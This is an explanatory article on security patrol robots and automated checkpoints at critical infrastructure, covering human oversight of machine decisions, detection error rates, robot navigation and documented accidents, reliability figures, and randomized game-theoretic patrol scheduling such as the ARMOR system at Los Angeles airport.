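# Autonomous security patrols and automated checkpoints at critical infrastructure: machine decisions, human oversight and assurance

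## What patrol robots and automated checkpoints do

A patrol robot is a machine that travels around a site without a driver, observes it and reports what it finds. An automated checkpoint is a point of passage, such as an airport security lane or a factory gate, where a machine makes at least part of the decision to clear, stop or refer a person or bag. Both are now used at power plants, airports, ports, data centres and other critical infrastructure, meaning sites and networks whose failure would endanger many people or essential services.

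The machines vary widely in form. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) described office robots five feet tall that glided at three miles an hour, checking for anything from a broken fire alarm to suspicious activity. By 2026, four-legged robots were walking data-centre campuses, Dubai's police had exhibited a driverless patrol vehicle, and a Chinese manufacturer had sold humanoid robots for a trial project near the Vietnamese border. Some checkpoints have no moving robot. At an airport, the machine may be software that examines a scanner image and can clear the bag without anyone viewing the image. The EU calls this automated prohibited items detection (APID).

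### From sensor to response

Whatever the machine looks like, the security work runs through the same five steps:

1. **Observe.** A camera, thermal sensor, microphone or scanner records a place, a person or a bag.
2. **Raise an alarm.** Software, or a person watching, judges that something may be a threat and needs attention. The machine's report to that effect is an alarm.
3. **Assess.** A person or a machine decides whether the alarm is real.
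4. **Decide.** Someone chooses what to do: nothing, a spoken warning, a bag search, a guard, the police.
5. **Respond.** People or machines carry the choice out.

An ordinary surveillance camera automates only observation, and a guard watching the screens does the rest. Patrol robots and automated checkpoints also automate the alarm. How much more they automate varies, and the industry's descriptions of this are less precise than they first appear.

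ASIS International's *Securing Today with Tomorrow's Tech*, by Ryan Okerstrom, a vice president at the security firm Huffmaster, describes what security robots and related systems can do in general, without results from any named site. In his account, robots follow set routes with cameras, thermal sensors and motion detectors, staff in a command centre receive the live feeds and alerts, and human oversight always remains. But in several of his examples, machines also assess events or respond to them. Cameras that can tell a human being from an object filter out false information before a guard has to deal with it, which is a form of assessment. When someone finds a suspicious package, the command centre's software can send a robot to investigate at the same moment as it notifies staff, so the robot begins to respond before any person has approved the decision to send it.

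Machines perform physical response less than any other step. The patrol robots in this section can talk, follow people, and carry a first-aid kit, but a guard or police officer stops and searches people. Automated checkpoints differ because they can stop a visitor by keeping a gate shut.

### When a person can still intervene

Engineers often describe a person's role in this chain as human in the loop, human on the loop or human out of the loop, depending on when, if at all, the person can act. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. For example, a robot flags an unattended bag, and no guard moves until someone in the control room sends one. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, as when a robot drives its route and an operator (the person, on site or remote, who receives the alarms and can intervene)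 has a stop button. With a human out of the loop, the action is over before anyone could have looked.

The labels describe single actions better than whole machines. One patrol robot may need a person's approval to call out a guard, drive on its own unless a person interrupts, and brake for a pedestrian without any human involvement. Buyers therefore learn little from a claim that a product "keeps a human in the loop" unless the seller specifies which action the human approves.

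A right to interrupt can also easily become worthless in practice. At the entrance gates in Okerstrom's article, a robot checks a visitor's face or other biometric data against a database of authorised people, while staff monitor from a safe distance and react to alerts. If the robot wrongly accepts a stranger, no alert goes out, so the staff have nothing to react to, even though they could formally interrupt. If the gate opens on a match, the stranger is inside within seconds.

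A street robot in Shenzhen raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) describes a machine that directs vehicles, detects violations and issues voice warnings at a busy junction with no police officer on site. Someone may still supervise it remotely, but a spoken warning lasts a few seconds, so the supervisor could prevent a mistaken one only if they were already watching that junction. This would be even harder for an operator following several robots at once.

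### Four deployments

**Data centres.** The best-known patrol robot is Spot, a four-legged machine about the size of a medium dog, made by the American company Boston Dynamics. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece ...* (Angelo, 2026) cites company figures, first reported by Business Insider, that put Spot's price between $175,000 and $300,000, depending on the equipment. A competing robot, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, starts at $165,000, according to *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs). Boston Dynamics reports a "huge, huge uptick" in interest from data centres. The United States has about 5,000 data centres, but only a "handful" have a Vision 60, mainly to guard the outer perimeter, according to Ghost Robotics' chief growth officer, Michael Subhan.

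Much of these robots' work is closer to maintenance than to guarding. Spot walks a programmed route and detects leaks, puddles, odd noises and temperature changes. At Novva Data Centers in West Jordan, Utah, a team of Spots collects environmental data, checks equipment and flags anomalies to on-site staff, and thermal images can reveal an overheating power unit before it causes an outage. Utah Business' *This robot dog can patrol your data center* reports that the company uses the robots because regular human patrols of its 100-acre campus are difficult. The machine therefore decides which readings look abnormal, and people decide what to do about them. Jacobs writes that operators watch the live video and "make the final calls", but this is the article's own summary, and it quotes neither manufacturer on the point.

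The financial case is weaker than the prices suggest. Boston Dynamics estimates that a buyer recovers the cost "within two years", according to Angelo's article, or in 18 months, according to Jacobs's. Jacobs compares the price with the cost of a human guard, about $150,000 a year. At that rate, a $175,000 Spot costs as much as 14 months of one guard and a $300,000 Spot as much as two years, before any running costs. But the comparison holds only if the robot replaces a guard, and Subhan says of the Vision 60 that "we're not there to replace the human guard". If the guard stays, the savings must come from elsewhere, perhaps from faults that the robot catches early, and neither article gives a figure for those savings.

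Terminal Bersepadu Selatan in Kuala Lumpur, one of Malaysia's busiest interstate bus hubs, is trialling a wheeled robot alongside its human guards. Every claim about the robot in The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal* comes from the chairman of Soulsec, the terminal's security contractor. He says it costs about 150,000 ringgit (some 46,900 Singapore dollars), recognises faces, and detects unattended bags, smoking, blocked paths, overcrowding and people lying on the ground. He says the robot then alerts a controller in the control room, who assesses the situation, can speak to bystanders through the robot's loudspeaker, and dispatches the nearest guard.

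Of the four, this one divides the work most clearly. The robot observes and raises the alarm, the controller assesses the situation and decides what to do, and guards respond. The robot can help them by carrying a fire extinguisher, a first-aid kit and a defibrillator. In a fire, staff can direct it to an exit, where it broadcasts evacuation instructions.

**Dubai's robotic patrol.** The DPR2 is a four-wheeled electric vehicle that Dubai Police developed with the company Micropolis and exhibited at the World Police Summit 2026. It is meant particularly for residential neighbourhoods, so it is more a related case than an example of infrastructure security. Gulf News' *Robotic patrol can detect wanted individuals, vehicles and suspicious activity* reports that its software looks for the faces of wanted people, wanted number plates, people carrying blades, street fights and thefts. When the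 software detects suspected criminal behaviour, it alerts the police Operations Room, and officers take any further action.

The division of work between machine and people resembles the one in Kuala Lumpur, but the machine makes judgements that require more interpretation. Checking a number plate against a wanted list is a simple match, whereas here software makes the first judgement about whether two men are fighting or fooling about, or whether someone is stealing a bicycle or unlocking it. Gulf News gathered its account at the police's exhibition stand and doesn't give error rates or the number of vehicles in service.

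**The Fangchenggang crossing.** Fangchenggang is a coastal city in Guangxi, China, on the border with Vietnam. In late November 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTech Robotics announced a contract there for its Walker humanoid robots, but news reports differ on who the customer is and what the money covers. Channels TV's *Humanoid Robots To Trial Guiding Crowds At Chinese Border Crossings*, an AFP report, names the customer as a humanoid robot testing centre near the border and gives the value as $37 million. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü names the local government instead. Arise News' *China To Deploys Humanoid Robots For Border Patrol Duties Along Vietnam Frontier* presents the whole sum as a contract to deploy robots at the crossing. But according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*, the money (264 million yuan) covers a data collection and testing centre and an AI education project, so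 dividing it by the number of robots would not give a price per robot.

Reports agree more on what the robots do there. *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (Wojciechowska, 2026) describes Walker S2 robots that patrol the passenger terminal's corridors, detect crowding, direct people into queues and answer routine customs questions in several languages. In the freight area, separate units read the barcodes and serial numbers on containers and compare them with customs databases. Officers review the data in a command centre, and complex security decisions and law enforcement still require human oversight. On this account, the machines decide where a queue should form and whether a container's code matches its record, while officers make the decisions with legal consequences.

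The two articles warrant some caution because neither Wojciechowska nor Sözcü quotes a border official or the company, and they differ even on the robot's height (1.76 metres in one, about 1.68 in the other). Sözcü adds that the customs authority has not settled who is liable if a robot makes a mistake during passport control, although neither article lists passport control among the robot's tasks. When UBTech announced the deal, it did not say whether artificial intelligence would run the robots or people would operate them remotely, in which case people would be doing some of the steps that look automated.

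### Two ways to be wrong

None of these accounts says how often the machine is right. Four measures would answer that, and a worked example shows how they fit together. The numbers are invented. A machine checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats:

| | Machine raises an alarm | Machine raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat (100)** | Hit: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| **Harmless case (99,900)** | False alarm: 999 | Correct clearance: 98,901 |

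The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The *base rate* is the share of all observed cases that are real threats, here 0.1%. *Precision* is the share of alarms raised by real threats, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

Readers new to the subject often find the last figure surprising, since a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate sound like a good machine. The reason is the base rate. Harmless cases outnumber threats by 999 to one, so even a small slice of them swamps the real alarms. In general:

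precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If only ten of the 100,000 cases are threats and the machine's error rates stay the same, precision drops below 1%. Whoever receives the alarms must then dismiss more than a hundred false ones for each real one. A single accuracy figure does not show this. In the table's example, a machine that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

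The two errors trade off against each other. Detection software usually gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless people and bags, and raising it has the opposite effect. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many missed threats to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

These measures suit checkpoints better than patrols because each bag at a checkpoint is a separate case that can be counted. A robot that films a fence for eight hours produces no obvious number of harmless cases, so its false alarm rate depends on how the tester divides the video. The hit rate also depends on which intruders the tester counts. At three miles an hour, the speed of Kingson's office robots, a robot on a three-mile loop passes each point once an hour, and an intruder who crosses behind it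 raises no alarm. A tester who counts only intruders who came within range of the sensors will report a much better hit rate than one who counts everybody who got in.

The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the left, because a machine that raises no alarm has also decided that the case needs no further look. In the example, it made that decision 98,911 times. A person has a chance to correct a false alarm during assessment, but usually nobody reviews a miss. If people assess only alarms, they see 1,089 of the 100,000 cases and none of the ten missed threats. The officers in Dubai's Operations Room can reject a mistaken match with a wanted face, but they receive no alert when the software fails to match a face that is on the list. Live video helps somewhat, since a guard who happens to be watching may notice what the software missed. When software clears a bag without a human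 viewer, nobody has that chance to notice a miss.

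## How patrol robots move, break down and injure people

A patrol robot can observe only the places it reaches, so its value as a guard depends on whether it can travel a site for weeks without getting lost, getting stuck or hitting anyone. Researchers have published detailed accounts of how these robots navigate. There is much less evidence on how often commercial patrol robots break down or injure people, and most of it comes from the manufacturers.

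### From map to movement

One of the fullest public accounts of a working security robot comes from STRANDS, an EU-funded research project that ran wheeled robots in security and care settings in 2014 and 2015. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes a robot that patrolled an office building of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, England, checking whether fire exits were open and looking for people moving in unusual ways.

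To map the site for navigation, engineers first drive the robot around it while its laser scanner measures the distance to walls and other surfaces. Software combines the measurements into a floor plan. STRANDS kept this plan fixed for the whole deployment because walls and other static features dominated the building, even though people, doors and furniture moved every day. The engineers marked important points on the plan by hand, such as either side of a doorway, and the links between them.

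The robot's software must then work out where the robot is on the map, a step called localisation. STRANDS used a common method, adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, which keeps many guesses of the robot's position. When the wheels turn, the software shifts every guess by the distance travelled. It then compares the latest laser scan with what the map predicts for each guessed position, drops the guesses that fit badly and copies those that fit well, so the guesses gather around the true position. Small errors can still build up, and STRANDS limited them by resetting the position whenever the robot docked at its charger, which stood at a known point on the map.

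The software plans a route by picking a chain of links that leads to the next task. Hawes and colleagues confined their robot to links in areas they knew to be passable and marked other areas as no-go zones. The software also logged how long each link took and how often the robot got through, and later favoured the quick and reliable ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, from a student project on patrol robots made by the American company Knightscope, describes a similar approach. A security officer selects points to visit, and the software joins them with a path that stays inside predefined lanes.

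Robots use obstacle detection to avoid objects that are missing from their map. The STRANDS software repeatedly calculated which speeds and turns the robot could reach in the next moment, projected where each would take it, rejected those that would end in a collision and chose among the rest. This works only for obstacles that the sensors pick up, so if a camera or laser misses a table leg, the software may choose a path that runs into it.

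The last layer is a safety circuit that can stop the machine whatever the navigation software is doing. On the STRANDS robots, pressure on the bumper triggered a hardware cut-off that prevented the motors from driving. Many industrial vehicles also carry a laser scanner that cuts the drive when anything enters a zone around the machine, and robot safety standards set requirements for such circuits. Keeping the circuit separate from the navigation software matters because that software is complicated and sometimes crashes. In the 2014 STRANDS deployments, crashes and deadlocks in the project's early software caused most of the failures.

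### Wheels, legs and flight

Wheeled robots use little energy, carry heavy batteries easily and stay upright when their power fails. But they can get stuck on ordinary surfaces. During the two STRANDS deployments of 2015, the robots tried 263 times to free themselves from carpet by driving the motors harder, and succeeded only 16 times. Stairs stop most wheeled robots, and a robot that reaches a descending flight can fall.

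Legs let a patrol robot cross much of the terrain that wheels handle poorly. Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don't Have To* describes a patrol version of Boston Dynamics' Spot, sold by Asylon, that can climb stairs, cross uneven surfaces and manoeuvre through tight spaces. But a legged robot has many more motorised joints that can fail than a wheeled one, and it must balance all the time. Cutting the power is the simplest emergency stop for a wheeled robot, but it can make a standing legged robot collapse, possibly onto a bystander, so the legged robot needs to sit down under control first.

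A drone can fly quickly to a distant fence without crossing the ground in between, but it has the least margin for error of the patrol robots when something goes wrong. Strong wind can push it off course, and it falls if it loses power. To stop, it must either hover, which drains the battery, or find somewhere to land.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot on the ground covers some distance while its sensors and software react, and more while it brakes:

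stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, roughly a brisk walk, needs 1.2 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while braking. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed to 3 metres per second raises the total to 3.9 metres. At the original speed, a wet floor that halves the deceleration raises the total from 1.2 to 1.95 metres.

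The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary. The robot in the example takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and a child running towards it at 2 metres per second covers another 2.6 metres in that time. The software would need to react when the child was still 3.8 metres away. Even then, the child could still run into the stopped robot.

A remote operator with a stop button can do little to prevent a nearby collision, so the robot itself has to protect against one. If the video delay and the operator's reaction time total two seconds, the robot travels 3.75 metres before it stops.

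### The Knightscope accidents

Two of the best-documented patrol-robot accidents involved the Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot that is about five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds. On 7 July 2016, a K5 patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy. The company and the boy's mother agree that the robot and the boy made contact but disagree about how it happened.

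In its incident report, Knightscope (2016) stated that the child left his guardians and ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. According to the company, he then ran backwards into the robot's front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell, leaving him with a scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling. But his mother, Tiffany Teng, told the television station ABC7 that the robot hit her son's head, knocked him face down and kept moving, running over his right foot, which swelled but did not break (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). The shopping centre took its K5s off patrol while it investigated (The Mercury News, 2016, *Stanford Shopping Center*).

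Knightscope, which had the robot's recordings, said in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* that the video showed the robot veering away and stopping before the boy ran into it. This would be strong evidence for the company if an outside investigator had confirmed it. Knightscope's report also noted that the sensors registered no vibration alert and that the motors did not fault, which they would have done on meeting an obstacle. But by the company's own account, the boy ran directly into the machine and triggered neither signal, so their absence cannot settle whether a wheel also went over his foot.

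Knightscope added that its K5s had driven more than 25,000 miles and operated for more than 35,000 hours, typically at about one mile per hour, without any earlier reported incident. Teng said that a guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child days before. Her account is second-hand, but counts of reported incidents can miss minor collisions because the manufacturer may never hear of them. The operating time was also short, equal to about four years of continuous work by one robot. At one injury per 35,000 hours, a fleet of 100 robots running day and night would injure about 25 people a year. The true rate could be many times lower or several times higher, since one event cannot establish it, but the company's record was too short to show that such accidents were rare.

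A year later, on 17 July 2017, a K5 nicknamed Steve fell into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, D.C. Kristian De Meo of MRP Realty, which manages the complex, told NPR that Knightscope had spent a little over a week on site programming the robot and mapping the property (Boise State Public Radio, 2017). According to Bisnow's *Suicide Robot*, the managers checked the outdoor security cameras and concluded that nobody had pushed it. The robot had left its mapped route and fallen down steps into the water, but nobody was hurt.

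Knightscope blamed the robot's fall on a skid. Its vice president of marketing and sales told Robitzski, in *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*, that the software for detecting wheel slip had missed a skid caused by a "loose brick surface treatment", which left the robot's system for identifying drops unsuitable "for that instance". The explanation does not spell out how missing the skid affected the detection of drops. The skidding wheels may have given the software a false position, so that the steps were closer than it calculated. According to Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, the company based its finding on data from the robot's black box and sent a replacement within 48 hours.

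Both accidents involved early machines. Knightscope has since moved its whole fleet to a fifth-generation K5, so the accidents are weak evidence of how often a current K5 would fail. They are more useful for identifying kinds of failure to test for, such as not detecting light contact or, on some ground, measuring distance wrongly from wheel turns.

### Recent incidents

Newer machines still miss obstacles. On 28 September 2026 a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table in the square outside Hwajeong Station and broke about 20 flowerpots. The robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle, according to *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* (김, 2026). The police had introduced the robot in February to cover places such as camera blind spots. The table was there for a campaign promoting flowers and farm produce, so a map made in February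 could not have included it, and the robot could rely only on its sensors to avoid the table.

Delivery robots share pavements with many more strangers than most patrol robots do, and their accidents show how similar machines can cause harm in public. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine bus passengers were injured. The chief operating officer of Starship Technologies, the robot's developer, said that its light sensor had not worked properly and that darkness and a lit billboard behind the signals might have confused the system (El Cronista, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, 2026). The braking injured the passengers, so a safety test that looks only at collisions between robots and people would miss this kind of harm.

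A robot can also cause harm without moving. In March 2026 an elderly woman in Macau noticed a humanoid robot standing behind her and went to hospital as a precaution, though she had no physical injury. The Indian Express' *'Tech needs manners'* (2026) reports that the operator, a local education centre that used the robot for promotions, said it had been waiting for her to move along a narrow pavement.

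### How long robots run between failures

Injuries are rare enough that a site may run a robot for years without one. Breakdowns are routine, and STRANDS measured them more openly than any manufacturer discussed here. It counted a run as over when the robot suffered a failure it could not recover from, or when an expert had to step in without the robot having requested help. The results from its two security deployments were:

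| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 21 days | 35 days 3 hours |
| Separate runs | 18 | 2 |
| Longest run | 6 days 19 hours | 28 days |
| Distance travelled | 20.64 km | 44.25 km |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 18.27% | 51.10% |

The average run rose from 28 hours to more than 17 days after the team made the software more robust. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Hawes and colleagues believed this run was the longest continuous one by any indoor service robot capable of several tasks. They compare it with the earlier CoBot project, whose four robots covered more than 1,000 kilometres over three years, but in 3,199 runs averaging 23 minutes. The CoBots could not recharge by themselves, so their short runs do not mean they broke down every 23 minutes.

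A run of 28 days without a failure could include help from office workers, so it does not show that a site could leave the robot alone. After a bumper contact, the robot used its screen and voice to ask people nearby to push it clear. Over the 2015 security and care deployments together, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from bumper contacts, blocked paths and carpet, or about 37 a day. Only 900 succeeded, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. The robots also worked mostly in office hours, when people were around to help. A patrol robot that got stuck at night in an empty building would have nobody to push it clear.

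A later research robot was in use for a somewhat larger share of the time. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that patrolled between waypoints for 16 days and asked people without masks to put one on. The robot spent 69% of an eight-hour working day patrolling. It had no hardware errors, and the researchers could fix all but one of the software problems by logging in remotely.

Commercial fleets have covered far more ground, but their owners publish distances and hours rather than failures. Knightscope claimed 527,000 commercial operating miles in *By The Numbers* (2020). *Knightscope K5 robot*, published by Uncrewed Systems Technology, later put Knightscope's fleet total above 2.5 million hours. Asylon reports that DroneDog has patrolled more than 150,000 miles, according to Equipment World. All three are vendor figures, and a buyer cannot calculate a breakdown rate from them without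 the number of breakdowns.

Financial results give only indirect evidence of the robots' reliability. Knightscope attributed a 4% rise in its 2024 service revenue partly to "improved ASR uptime" (ASR is its term for an autonomous security robot). Quartz, summarising the year's results, instead mentioned more installed robots, and noted that service costs rose because of outsourced field service and scrap. Uptime and repair costs can rise together, for instance if a company sends technicians out sooner.

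### From failures to uncovered hours

A site manager needs to know how many hours the route will go unpatrolled. Availability, the share of time that a machine is fit to work, gives most of the answer:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes 4 hours to repair has an availability of 100 ÷ 104, or 96.2%. That leaves about 6.5 hours uncovered in a 168-hour week. Repair time includes waiting for a technician or a spare machine, and it can easily matter more than the failure rate. Knightscope replaced its robot in Washington within 48 hours. If each repair took 48 hours, availability would fall to 67.6%, leaving more than 54 hours a week uncovered.

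Renting a robot passes the risk of breakdowns to the supplier only as long as the supplier can send someone to repair it. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter of that year, reports lower subscription revenue from robots and warns of "substantial doubt" about the company's ability to stay in business. A buyer could reasonably ask who would repair the fleet if the company failed.

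Availability figures usually don't count charging as downtime, since a robot on its charger is not broken. The STRANDS robot could run for 12 hours on one charge. Knightscope says its robots charge for minutes at a time and keep recording in every direction. While charging, the robot works as a fixed camera, which is useful but doesn't cover the rest of the route. If a robot with 96.2% availability spent a quarter of its working time at the charger, it would be on patrol for only about 72% of the week. Getting stuck can reduce patrol time further, because a robot that cannot return to its charger eventually runs flat.

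Rain and ice lengthen braking distances, and water or dirt on a lens can hide obstacles. Asylon keeps its robot in an enclosed charging house with environmental controls, which protects it only between patrols. Knightscope claimed in 2020 that its robots worked "in all types of environmental conditions", but did not publish failure rates for rain, snow or heat.

**Lost connection.** A robot that navigates with its own computers can keep driving when its radio link drops, but its alarms and video no longer reach the operator, and the remote stop button no longer works. The designer must decide whether the robot should then carry on and store its recordings, return to its charger or stop. DroneDog reduces the risk of losing contact by using both the mobile network and a local mesh of radio links. Remote repairs like those that kept Sobi running also need a connection, so during a network fault,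 someone may have to visit the site to fix a problem that could otherwise be fixed remotely in minutes.

### When stopping is not safe

A machine's safe state is the condition it enters when it detects a fault. For a wheeled robot this usually means standing still, which protects the people around it but leaves the rest of its route unguarded. Safety engineers would accept many needless stops to avoid one injury, but security managers want fewer because each one opens a gap in the patrol.

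Setting the sensitivity of obstacle detection resembles setting an alarm threshold. A robot that reacts to every shadow will often stop needlessly, but with a less sensitive setting it will eventually drive into something. An intruder could also exploit a cautious robot by standing in its way.

Safety after an accident depends heavily on who may restart the robot. At Stanford, the K5 resumed its patrol by itself once the guardians had picked up the child and the path was clear. This kept the gap in the patrol short, but nobody had yet examined the robot or established what had happened. A lawsuit in Arizona alleges a more dangerous restart. According to Gazeta.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026), Trudy Perez claims that a Starship delivery robot turned round, knocked her down in a university car park and then moved towards her again as she lay on the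 ground.

The Carnegie Mellon system uses a stricter rule for suspicious events. After the robot has gone to investigate one, it resumes its patrol only when an officer clicks "Dismiss". Applied to safety stops, the same rule would prevent a blind restart, but every stop would last until someone attended to it. If a robot stopped 20 times a day and an operator took three minutes to clear each stop, it would lose an hour of patrol time a day. That is seven hours a week, slightly more than the 6.5 hours lost to breakdowns in the earlier example.

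Standing still can also be the wrong response for bystanders. A robot that freezes in a doorway can block an evacuation, and one that freezes on a road can cause a second crash. Accounts differ on where the robot waited after the Tallinn accident. El Cronista reports that, according to Starship's chief operating officer, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and then contacted the support team so that it could leave the roadway. In The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the company says the robot's data showed it had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The city's transport company complained that the robot had left before the police arrived. Moving off the road was probably safer for traffic, but it also changed the accident scene.

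A site can plan for the conflict before it buys the robot. It can mark places where the robot must never stop, such as fire exits and vehicle lanes, so that the robot moves clear before stopping if its steering and sensors still work. It can also set every safety stop to alert the control room, and keep a guard, a second robot or a fixed camera ready to cover the rest of the route.

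## How a patrol detects an intruder and raises an alarm

A patrol robot detects an intruder only if it passes while the intruder is in view and its software recognises what the sensors recorded. Better cameras and software mainly improve recognition. On a large site, the robot may be more likely to miss an intruder because it was somewhere else than because its software failed to recognise them.

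### Patrol intervals

Suppose a robot passes a storage yard every 60 minutes, and an intruder needs 10 minutes there in plain view. If the intruder arrives at a random moment, the chance that the robot comes by within those 10 minutes is 10 ÷ 60, or one in six. But an intruder who has watched the yard for a few hours can start just after the robot passes and leave 50 minutes before it returns, so the robot won't see them however good its camera is.

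The obvious remedy is to make the gaps unpredictable. Suppose the robot passes at completely random times that average one pass an hour, a pattern that mathematicians call a Poisson process. Seeing the robot go by now tells the intruder nothing about when it will return. The chance of at least one pass during the intrusion is:

chance of a pass = 1 − e^(−time in view ÷ average gap)

If an intruder is in view for 10 minutes and passes are 60 minutes apart on average, this gives about 15%, whatever the intruder knows. The figure is slightly below one in six because random passes sometimes bunch together. A second pass during the same intrusion adds little and leaves fewer passes for other times.

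*Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2019) shows how a defender can recover the difference. In the yard example, the solution divides time into ten-minute slots and sends a robot past at the start of each slot with a probability of one in six, drawn independently each time. Every ten-minute intrusion includes the start of exactly one slot, so it has a one-in-six chance of meeting a robot and never meets two. Watching the robots does not help the intruder, which matters because ground robots are easy to see.

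| Schedule (one pass an hour on average) | Intruder arrives at random | Intruder watches first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 60 minutes | 16.7% | 0% |
| Completely random | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Lin's ten-minute slots | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The slots work this well only if the defender knows how long an intrusion takes. An intruder who needs five minutes and knows when the slots begin can start just after one and finish before the next. Completely random passes would still catch about 8% of these five-minute intrusions. Few sites can know how fast an intruder will work, so completely random passes are probably safer.

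A single robot may be unable to follow either schedule. If its loop takes an hour, it cannot return to the yard after ten minutes, so random timing at the same average rate requires a shorter loop or more robots.

Random schedules also produce some very long gaps. With an average of one pass an hour, about one gap in seven lasts more than two hours, and one in 55 lasts more than four. A US rule on nuclear material, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a guard to patrol an unoccupied storage area at least every four hours unless the area has intrusion alarms. A completely random patrol averaging one pass an hour would break that limit about three times a week. The site could cap the gaps at four hours, but a watcher who had seen nothing for three hours and 50 minutes would then know that a patrol was due within ten minutes.

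Random timing makes a patrol slower to find faults, which occur regardless of the robot's schedule. If a leak starts at a random moment and continues, a robot on a fixed hourly schedule finds it after 30 minutes on average. Completely random passes averaging one an hour take 60 minutes, because a leak is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) proves a related result for a repeating patrol that visits a place twice per cycle, showing that two equally long visits with equal gaps between them minimise the expected time to detection. Since data-centre robots spend much of their time looking for faults, their owners may have to choose between finding leaks quickly and surprising intruders.

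### Randomised routes as a game

A site also has to decide where to patrol, and giving every place the same chance of a visit is usually a mistake. Suppose a guard can cover only one of two gates each night. An intruder gains 3 points by getting through the north gate, which leads to the control room, or 1 point by getting through the south gate, which leads to a car park. The intruder gains nothing if the gate is guarded.

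Suppose a guard can cover only one of two gates each night, and an intruder gains 3 points by entering through the north gate unguarded, 1 point through the south gate unguarded, and nothing if the gate is covered. If the guard always covers the north gate, an intruder who has watched goes south and gains 1 point. If the guard chooses by coin toss each night, the intruder goes north and gains 1.5 points on average, which is worse for the guard than always covering the north gate. The guard does best by covering the north gate on three nights in four, chosen at random, and the south gate on the others. The intruder can then expect 3 × ¼ = 0.75 points at the north gate and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 at the south, so knowing the odds doesn't help.

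Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other observes it and chooses the best reply. The best-known security application is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), which has scheduled police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007 and dog patrols in its terminals since November of that year. The operator of a robot fleet faces the same choice of where to send patrols when there are too few to cover every location.

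*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how ARMOR worked. The police and researchers estimated how much each type of attacker would gain, and the police would lose, from an attack on each road or terminal. Software then calculated the best probability of using each combination of checkpoints and picked one combination at random. In the paper's example, the police can staff two of three checkpoints, A, B and C, and C protects little of value. The software might choose A and B 70% of the time, and A and C or B and C 15% of the time each. A and B are then each staffed 85% of the time and C 30%, so an attacker can't be sure that even C will be unguarded. Officers could change the selection, but the software warned them if a change made the schedule too predictable.

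Nobody has shown directly that ARMOR made the airport safer. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), co-written by some of ARMOR's developers, lists seven stops in January 2009 at which officers found firearms, but describes the record as "not conclusive". The police had previously run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence. They now ran several because their budget had grown, so the finds could reflect the extra checkpoints rather than the better schedule. It was also impossible to count the attackers whom the checkpoints had deterred.

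Taylor and colleagues also report a calculation in which three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal probabilities. Both schedules were scored with the same estimates of gains and losses that ARMOR used to choose its schedule. The calculation therefore doesn't test those estimates, and it shows how much the weighting matters only if they are right.

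The best field evidence for game-based patrol schedules comes from fare-dodging, where incidents are common enough to count. In a 21-day comparison on the Los Angeles subway in 2013, patrols using such a schedule caught significantly more fare-dodgers than the usual patrols (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *AI for Social Impact*). An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers redesigned it to allow for interruptions. Schedules for robots that get stuck or stop for pedestrians would need the same allowance.

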